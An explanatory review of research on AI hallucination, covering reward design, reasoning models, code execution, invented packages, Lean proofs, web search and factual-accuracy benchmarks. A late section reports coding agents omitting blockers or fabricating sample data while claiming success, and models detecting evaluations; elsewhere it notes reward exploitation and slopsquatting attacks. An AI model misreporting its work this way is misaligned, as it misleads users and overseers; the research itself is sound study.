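The easiest facts to reward are short answers that a program can compare with a stored one, but even then the program can reject a correct answer. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which country the town of Limbang splits in two. The stored answer is "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei, so a program that requires an exact match would mark "Brunei" wrong.

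A long answer may contain dozens of claims. A checker has to separate them, find evidence on each and decide whether the evidence supports it. Developers usually need another language model for at least part of this work. Fan and colleagues estimate that even a small training run needs about 120,000 sentence checks, based on 100 steps with 24 questions each, 16 attempts per question and about three sentences per attempt. Unit tests for code take much less computation to run, although someone still has to write them.

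Fan and colleagues also worry that a language model used as a checker will tend to lack the same rare facts as the model in training, which would make it least reliable where that model most needs correction. Giving the checker documents reduces this problem only if they cover the claim. A Python interpreter doesn't have this weakness, because it runs an unusual program by the same rules as a common one.

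### Whether reasoning training increases hallucination

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and much of their skill comes from training with verifiable rewards in mathematics and code. OpenAI released two of them, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. The results in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) became a common reason to suspect that such training increases hallucination. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 gave wrong answers 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier o1.

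However, o3 was also right more often than o1, at 59% against 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims, both accurate and inaccurate. If the shares of right and wrong answers are out of the same questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. On SimpleQA, the gap in wrong answers was smaller, at 51% for o3 and 44% for o1. These results are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because o1 is a reasoning model too. So is gpt-5-thinking-mini, which came a few months after o4-mini and gave far fewer wrong answers.

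Yao and colleagues compared a range of open reasoning models with the models they were built from, or the closest available versions. They sorted the reasoning models into three groups by training method. The first group was trained on worked examples of long reasoning and then with verifiable rewards, the second with rewards alone, and the third on examples alone, usually from a stronger model. The table gives accuracy before and after this training for two models from each group. TriviaQA is an easier set of factual questions than SimpleQA.

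| Recipe | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then rewards | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Examples, then rewards | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Rewards only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Rewards only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Examples only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
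| Examples only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with the full recipe improved on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Models with only one of the two stages mostly got worse, though one trained on rewards alone gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA while losing 20.1 on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues found that these models often repeated the same flawed reasoning. Models trained on rewards alone also gave final answers that did not match their reasoning. In both groups, the probability of an answer became a poorer guide to whether it was right.

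The study measures accuracy, so it counts abstentions and false answers alike as failures. It is therefore better evidence that some recipes damage recall than that they increase hallucination. The recipes also came from different developers and used different data. Fan and colleagues trained small models to answer factual questions and found that training on worked examples from a much larger model made results worse, even when training with rewards followed. They suspect that the small models were imitating reasoning they could not carry out, but they did not run a controlled test of this. The order of training stages is therefore not a dependable guide to the results.

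*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of writing out reasoning from the effect of training by testing the same three models with reasoning switched on and off. All three recalled more facts with reasoning on, even though most of the questions needed no logical steps. When the researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question, reasoning in some cases nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one right answer.

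Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. This filler raised accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Real reasoning helped more, because it often brought up related facts. For example, the model named the wrong tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but reached the right one when it reasoned by listing the kings in order.

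Factual mistakes in the reasoning had the opposite effect. On the same benchmark, 41.4% of attempts whose intermediate facts were all correct led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of attempts with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also concludes that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it already stores. Neither result shows that reasoning helps a model decide when to abstain. A model that reasons can find more right answers and still guess whenever it finds none. Whether it guesses depends heavily on what its training rewarded.

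### Giving facts a reward

Several research groups have tried to give factual answers the kind of reward that worked for code. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores wrong answers below abstentions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a little credit for refusing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) checks answers against web pages. Fan and colleagues compare short answers with stored ones and add a small reward based on Wikipedia. The table leaves out this Wikipedia reward and rewards for formatting. Its last column applies the earlier calculation to each method.

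| Method | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Fan and colleagues | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

Wei and colleagues also trained models with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which shows the effect of adding a middle level for abstentions. Suppose a model gives 16 responses to a question, of which one is right, ten are wrong and five are "I don't know". An ordinary reward makes the right answer more likely and lowers the probability of all the other responses equally. With three levels, the average reward is −0.56, so abstentions, which score 0, are above average and training makes them more likely too. If right answers outnumbered wrong ones, abstentions would score below average and become less likely.

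Before training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.1% right and 53.1% wrong on four sets of factual questions. Training with the ordinary reward raised these to 36.7% and 63.3%, and the model never abstained. The three-level reward cut wrong answers to 20.5%, with 31.0% right. Qwen2.5-7B's share of right answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Chen and colleagues wanted a reward that would also work for long answers. They took real user requests with factual content and collected up to ten web pages for each in advance. During training, a search program finds relevant passages in these pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole response for contradictions with them. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any. The share of false claims in Qwen3-4B's long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, while its average scores on ten tests of other abilities, including two of coding, barely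 changed.

The model kept these abilities partly because Chen and colleagues stopped the training if any of those scores dropped by more than 10%. On its own, the reward would favour a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, since this earns as much as a right answer and carries no risk. A second term in the training objective prevents this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. When Chen and colleagues made that term too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

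With suitable settings, the losses were small. In biographies by the larger Qwen3-8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. A competing reward, based on the share of supported claims, was easier to exploit because the model could add true but irrelevant statements or keep to generalities. Under this reward, its score on a test of general helpfulness dropped from 54.7 to 42.2.

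Even Wang and colleagues' small reward of 0.1 for refusing usually made it the better choice for Qwen3-4B on SimpleQA questions, because the model rarely knows the answers. Before training it got 2.7% right and 70.6% wrong. After training, wrong answers fell to 13.0% and right ones to 1.8%. The model also made about half as many claims in biographies, and its score on one of two mathematics competitions fell by 2.5 points. In another version of the training it lost about 7 points on both.

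The refusals also depended on the wording of the prompt. In a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when necessary. When they removed this instruction from the test, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. This suggests that the model had learned to follow the instruction rather than to be cautious in general. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers always include it.

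Fan and colleagues (May 2026) turned their Wikipedia counts of how often two subjects appear together into a reward, so that checking would take few resources. A sentence loses 0.3 points if its two main subjects never appear together in Wikipedia and gains 0.1 if they do so at least 20 times. Scoring each sentence separately lets training reinforce one part of a response and discourage another. On Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA accuracy rose from 71.9% to 76.5% with this method, but only to 72.9% when the researchers averaged the sentence rewards over the whole response.

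Accuracy rose in every case across six models and five benchmarks. Training took 3.2 hours on average, compared with at least 14.5 for rival methods that use language models as checkers. But the count doesn't measure whether a sentence states the right relationship between its subjects. The method also helped less with obscure facts. For OLMo-2-13B, accuracy rose by 9.0 points on the most popular quarter of subjects in one benchmark and by 3.7 on the rarest.

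Fan and colleagues' reward treats a refusal as an error, so the incentive to guess remains. Refusals fell sharply in the Qwen3 models, and Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models correctly answering questions they had previously declined. This may be true, but they report only accuracy in their main results, and accuracy would also rise if the models guessed more.

### Models that cannot tell what they know

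A penalty for wrong answers may not be enough, because it helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30% of the questions but is equally confident about all of them. With a penalty of 1, answering everything scores an average of −0.4 points per question, so its best policy is to abstain every time, which would stop it hallucinating but make it useless. A model with the same knowledge that could recognise which questions it knew would score 0.3 by answering only those.

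Wei and colleagues showed how much this ability matters by comparing the three-level reward with an older method, R-Tuning. For R-Tuning, they asked a model each training question 256 times and, if it was never right, trained it to answer "I don't know". On the four sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave 9.8% right answers and 11.3% wrong ones after R-Tuning, compared with 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong after training with the three-level reward. Both methods made the model cautious, but R-Tuning made it decline many more questions that it could have answered.

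*KARL* (2026) also notes that methods with explicit rewards for abstaining still cause models to refuse too often and lower their accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models.

The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested with stated penalties also judged their own knowledge poorly. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They nearly always abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

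These models did have some ability to tell what they knew, and training can improve it. After Chen and colleagues' training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the questions in one benchmark, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had become more selective without forgetting facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that judging one's confidence takes much less computation than being accurate, which would make good judgement of confidence a realistic goal even for small models.

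Penalties therefore seem useful but insufficient. They give developers a reason to improve how well a model judges its own answers, and methods such as the consistency check can help to some extent. But the check only catches errors that change from one attempt to the next. If a model repeats the same wrong date, catching the mistake requires evidence from outside the model.

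## What running code, proof checkers and web search catch and miss

A coding agent gets evidence from outside the model every time it runs a program and reads the result, and it uses that evidence to revise its code. This loop helped agents write Brainfuck, and developers use similar checks as rewards during training. The loop removes some false statements from an agent's work but leaves others, even in the same file.

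### An invented function and a wrong date

Suppose a user wants the total value of the orders in a file called `orders.jsonl`, which holds one order per line. The agent writes this Python program:

```python
import pandas as pd

# pandas has been available since 1998
orders = pd.read_jsonl("orders.jsonl")
print(orders["amount"].sum())
```

The program contains two false claims. pandas, a popular library for working with tables, has no function called `read_jsonl`, which Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, give as an example of an invented function. The date is also wrong, because Wes McKinney only began writing pandas in 2008. The two errors fare differently in the loop:

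1. The agent runs the program. Python skips the comment, because the # sign marks a note for human readers. It stops at the next line and reports that the module pandas has no attribute `read_jsonl`.
2. The agent's software adds this message to the model's input, so the model no longer depends on its memory of pandas alone.
3. The model rewrites the line as `pd.read_json("orders.jsonl", lines=True)`, which is a correct way to read such a file.
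4. The agent runs the program again, and it prints a total.

Running the program exposed the invented function within seconds, but rerunning it would never reveal the wrong date in the comment, because nothing the program does depends on that date. Even if the date were moved into a line that prints it, Python would print 1998 without an error.

Even the invented function might have gone unnoticed for longer in another part of the program, because Python looks up a function's name only when it reaches the line that uses it. If the agent had called `read_jsonl` only to load a backup when the main file was missing, the program could have run for months before the error appeared.

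### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

*CodeHalu* (2024) divides hallucinations in code into four types. The table adds an example of each and the likely result of running it.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | The code misuses or invents a variable, attribute or module | Calling `read_jsonl` | An error message |
| Mapping | The code confuses types, values or structures of data | Treating the text "12" as the number 12 | An error message or a wrong value |
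| Resource | The code needs more memory or other resources than the computer has | Loading a huge file all at once | Success on a small test file and a crash on the real one |
| Logic | The reasoning departs from the task or breaks down | Including cancelled orders in the total | A wrong total and no error message |

Logic errors now seem to be the main problem in generated code. *CodeTD* (2026) attributes about 78% of incorrect programs to them and finds that modern coding models rarely make syntax errors. It uses "hallucination" more broadly than usual, to mean any program that fails to solve the problem. If most faulty programs run without an error message, running a program once is a weak check of whether it is correct.

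A test can catch a logic error by comparing the output with the right answer, but only if whoever writes the test knows that answer. In the orders example, the writer has to know that cancelled orders don't count. If the agent writes its own tests, it may repeat its misunderstanding in them, and the faulty program will pass. *CodeTD* also notes that tests may be unavailable, incomplete, expensive or unsafe to run, and proposes a method that looks for signs of error inside the model before anyone runs the code.

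### Rarely used functions

Models get function names wrong more often when the functions are rare. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of calls to cloud services and recorded how often each function appears in public code. For rarely used functions, only 38.58% of GPT-4o's calls were valid. Supplying documentation raised this to 47.94%.

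Documentation could also hurt performance, which fell by 39.02 percentage points on common functions when a weak search tool often retrieved the wrong pages. These irrelevant pages caused errors on many functions that the model had used correctly without them. Jain and colleagues got better results by retrieving documentation only when a call was missing from an index of real functions or the model's confidence was low. This raised GPT-4o's score on the whole benchmark by 8.20 points.

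GPT-4o is now an old model, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The pattern is the same as for academic references. An agent could often detect an invalid call by trying it. But a call to a cloud service may require an account, cost money or change a live system, so an agent cannot always experiment as freely as it can with a local file.

### Invented packages

Programmers rely on packages, bundles of code that other people have published. The command `pip install pandas` downloads pandas from PyPI, the public registry for Python, and npm is a similar registry for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, trying to install it normally fails with an error as clear as the one for `read_jsonl`.

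The standard measurement of how often models invent package names comes from Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2025). They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the study's overall rate as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names.

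*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same prompts in April 2026. In the table, the first three columns of figures give the percentage of package mentions that were invented, and the last gives the percentage of responses with at least one invented package.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages | Responses affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
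| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4 mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response, because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, has similar rates to the commercial ones. Churilov concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has closed at the frontier, but one model is weak evidence, and smaller open models may still do much worse.

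Commercial models hardly improved. The lowest rate in the 2024 study was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo, and the lowest in 2026 was 3.63%, although coding models had become far more capable. This fits the view that better training helps less with isolated facts, such as package names, than with skills. The evidence is not conclusive, because two of the five models Churilov tested were small and cheap, GPT-5.4 mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and the Claude models ran without extended thinking. None of the models could look up packages in the registry, as a coding agent can.

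The models also invented more names when answering questions written by a language model than when answering questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help. Churilov suggests that the artificial questions may be further from the training data. The Stack Overflow questions may also have appeared in the training data with their answers.

Checking whether a package exists can produce false alarms. Churilov first compared the names with fixed lists from 2025 and reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. In November 2026, Churilov checked the live registries, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth. The most common false alarms came from correct programs that import a package under a name different from its registry name. For example, Python programs load the package PyYAML with `import yaml`.

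### Packages that someone else has registered

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that models tend to invent and uploads malicious code under it. The install command then succeeds, and the attacker's code can run as soon as the package is installed. An agent that installs the package to see if the name works may therefore have already caused the damage.

All five models in Churilov's study invented 104 of the same package names, and just over half of these are one character away from a real package's name. A single malicious package could therefore reach users of several companies' models. But within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using the names.

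Churilov accidentally left the list of shared names public for those six months, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. People registered about 1% of the published names and about 1% of the unpublished ones. The comparison was so small that it could only have detected a rise from 1% to about 10%, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had hosted malware before the registries removed them.

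Checking that a package exists in the registry doesn't catch every hallucinated package. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector for code from locally run models. It first checks whether a package is on PyPI, then uses a classifier to judge the package from its name and registry entry. Half of the hallucinated packages it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `tabula`, whose name resembles `tabula-py`, a well-known tool for extracting tables from PDF files.

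Churilov's rates leave out these cases, because a name counts as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it. So the share of package mentions that would install the wrong thing is probably higher than the table shows. Raj and Sahu's classifier may also flag some harmless packages, since it does not inspect their code. *PackMonitor* proposes stopping invented names while the model is still writing. Any such method needs a source of valid names, and if that source is the registry, an attacker can add a name by registering it.

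### Proof checkers

A unit test covers only the inputs somebody chose. A program could confirm that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n up to a million, but a proof covers every n. Lean is a language in which people and AI models write such proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted, so a plausible but false step fails, just as code that calls a nonexistent function does.

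Lean's kernel does not check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every number in a certain range is prime, but accidentally defines a range with no numbers in it. Lean will accept a very short proof, because the statement is true of an empty range. People have to check the theorem's wording, the definitions behind it and any axioms the proof adds. This takes far less work than checking the proof, but still requires expertise.

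In the largest test of this division of labour, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

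The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. They didn't need to follow the argument to know it was correct. People had also written the formal statement to be proved beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how a project added that statement and the zeta function to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

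A 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length, followed on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with separate computer checks.

A checked proof may still need human readers to explain why it works and how it relates to earlier research. Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and found a smaller result about the zeta function, which Anthropic announced in August 2026. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied the argument and compared it with previous work. Meanwhile, Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version of the proof, which passed the standard validation tool.

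Proofs written in ordinary prose don't have this protection. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions.

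The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. Lean's kernel rejects a sign error that breaks an argument, but such an error can survive in the prose around a checked proof or in a part that nobody has formalised. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only one day of scrutiny, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

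### New theorems and distance from the training data

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that models fail far from their training data. The training data could not have included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than 160 years without finding one. Language models can therefore do more than repeat or slightly rearrange what they have seen.

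The weaker claim that models become less reliable as tasks become less familiar still holds. A new proof can consist largely of familiar steps, just as the Brainfuck programs came from fairly ordinary Python. Number theory also has a large literature for models to learn from. The steps in solving an unsolved problem may therefore be closer to the training data than those in an easy exercise in an obscure language.

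A proof checker also lowers how reliable a system needs to be. If a model finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, Lean can reject the other 999 and leave the user with one that is certain to be valid. Successes selected in this way show what a system can do but not how often it fails. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), wrote that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, which is extraordinary for open problems but also means that it made no progress on most of them.

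Researchers can't test the more modest claim without knowing how the success rate changes with distance from the training data, and nobody has measured that distance for these problems. Alpöge also guided the early stages of the Riemann proof, so the proof shows what a mathematician and a model can do together.

### Web search as a checker for facts

Web search is the closest equivalent to running code for checking facts, but it returns documents without determining whether a claim is true. The model has to choose a good query, find a reliable page, read the relevant part and describe it accurately, and it can make a mistake at each step without seeing an error message.

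Search works very well for short questions with one clear answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues cite a SimpleQA score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, which is close to the highest achievable score because some of the questions are faulty. They designed a harder benchmark, HalluHard, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asks a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two answers, and the tested model is told to cite a source for every factual claim.

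An automatic judge then breaks the answers on law, research and medicine into separate claims and tests up to five from each answer. It searches for the source, opens the full text, including PDF files, and checks that the reference is real and correct and that its content supports the claim. For example, one answer correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time, so the claim counted as a hallucination.

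Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks the whole response for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist. The table shows the hallucination rates of two models with and without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
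| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped most with research and medicine, especially for Opus 4.5. In coding, it halved GPT-5.2's error rate, while Opus 4.5's rose slightly. That rise could easily be chance in a sample of 600 responses, as could GPT-5.2's small rise in legal cases. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

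The coding figures are not comparable with the rest of the table. One invented function makes a whole programming response count as a hallucination, while in the other subjects each claim counts separately. This makes the coding test stricter, but it is also more lenient because it doesn't count programs that use real functions and give the wrong answer. The models also couldn't run the code, so an agent with an interpreter would probably catch many of the invented functions without searching.

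The benchmark measures whether the cited source supports the claim, so a true statement with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination. The 84% rate for research questions can therefore include true claims. Wrong citations still matter to a reader who wants to follow up a reference.

Search prevented invented sources much better than it prevented inaccurate descriptions of real ones. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failure rate from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content only fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan, Delsad and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. They suggest that the gap between the models may come from their choice of sources, since Claude cited more encyclopedic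 pages and GPT more research papers.

The same imbalance appeared in code, where models invented function calls more often than packages. Fan, Delsad and colleagues suspect that models learn names and titles more easily because these appear all over the web, while how a function works or what a paper found may appear only in the full source. If so, checking that a source exists tests the part models already get right more often.

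In subjects that required citations, the models tended to hallucinate more in later answers, and they repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from their first answer. In coding, the hallucination rate fell as the conversation went on. Fan, Delsad and colleagues attribute this to the questions becoming narrower, as when a user first asks for a whole program and later for a fix to one function.

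In a separate test that didn't involve long answers, models were more likely to abstain when asked about a completely made-up artwork or paper than about a real but obscure one. Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest that a few traces of an obscure work in the training data are enough to encourage a guess. A model that searches only when a subject seems unfamiliar could therefore fail to search when it most needs to.

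The judge also makes mistakes. On more than 120 claims about research papers, its verdicts matched those of two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the content supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. Running code, by contrast, settles whether pandas has a function called `read_jsonl`.

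People do not always search for the title of a paper they cite, though this is an easy way to check that it exists. Retraction Watch reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, though the audit does not show how each false reference got into its paper. A title search would have exposed most of them.

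### What an agent reports about its own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short message about what it did. The user may rely on this message more than on the code, especially if the task took hours. Unit tests check the program but not the message, so a false statement in the message can go uncaught, like the wrong date in the comment.

Suppose `orders.jsonl` is missing. The agent could make up a few sample orders, run the program on them, and report that the program calculates the total correctly. The code may be fine and every test may pass, but the user will not know that the agent never saw the real data.

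OpenAI found omissions of this kind in two models it released in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

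OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". "Deception" suggests an intention to mislead, but an omission harms the user whether or not it is intentional. Added instructions help, which suggests that the models can often report the obstacle but don't do so by default.

OpenAI had looked for related behaviour before. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" under deceptive interactions with users. A broken search tool can do particular harm if the agent does not mention it, because the agent can still answer from memory, and a user who thinks the answer came from the web will trust it more than it deserves.

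*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports similar complaints from some early testers, who saw the new models end tasks too early or get stuck in unproductive loops despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. The testers' accounts are anecdotes and do not show how common the problem is.

OpenAI's own tests may not show this either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. If the model reports obstacles more carefully in tests than in ordinary work, the tests will understate the problem.

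A program can usually check an agent's account of its own work against a complete record, because the software can log every command the agent runs and every error message it receives. The program can confirm, for example, that the agent really ran the tests it reports as passing, or opened the file it describes. Important omissions are harder to check automatically, because someone has to decide which of the many errors in a long log the user needed to know about.

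## Measuring factual accuracy separately from general ability

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, measures how much a model retained from training and how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Both matter to the user when, for example, an agent's search tool breaks and the agent answers from memory. Jackson and colleagues designed the benchmark because most tests of coding, language and tool use measure how often a model succeeds, but not how often it makes something up.

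### Questions, instructions and grading

At its launch in November 2025, the benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then rewrote or discarded the ambiguous ones. It also discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests memory of one page rather than knowledge of Python. Jackson and colleagues checked that the questions were difficult by trying them on models from several companies. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, so a model with a poor score may still do well on everyday questions.

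The models have no web search or other tools. In the launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues argue that even a model that can search needs stored knowledge to choose its search terms. For example, MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that lacks this information might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get no useful results.

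The model is prompted to give only the answer, with no explanation, and to make clear when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model then gives each response one of the benchmark's four grades. At launch the grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose grades matched those of human graders more closely than the grades from the three other models Jackson and colleagues tried.

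The grader's instructions are strict about version numbers. If the reference answer is NumPy 1.5.0, "1.5" is incorrect. They are less consistent about quantities. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct where the reference is 100 million, but in another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct where the reference is 28. This probably affects few grades, and the same grader marks every model.

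### Two models on 100 questions

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy and the net score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index, count every question. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right, so despite its name, it is not the share of the model's answers that are false.

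Suppose two models each receive 100 questions, and neither gives any partially correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 36 |
| Wrong | 55 | 20 |
| Not attempted | 5 | 44 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 55/60 = 92% | 20/64 = 31% |
| Net score | −15 | 16 |

Model A has higher accuracy, but model B has a lower hallucination rate and a higher net score. A gives four more right answers than B but also 35 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if wrong answers do almost no harm. If each wrong answer subtracts L points, A scores 40 − 55L and B scores 36 − 20L, so A is ahead only when L is below about 0.11.

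Each measure can be calculated from the other two. The share of all questions that a model answered wrongly is its accuracy minus its net score, both in percentage points. For A, this is 40 − (−15) = 55.

### The launch results

Of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested at launch, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had net scores above zero. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions, while Claude 4.1 Opus, with an accuracy of 36%, was wrong on about 31%.

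Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may be suited to using tools, since it can send questions it cannot answer to a search engine.

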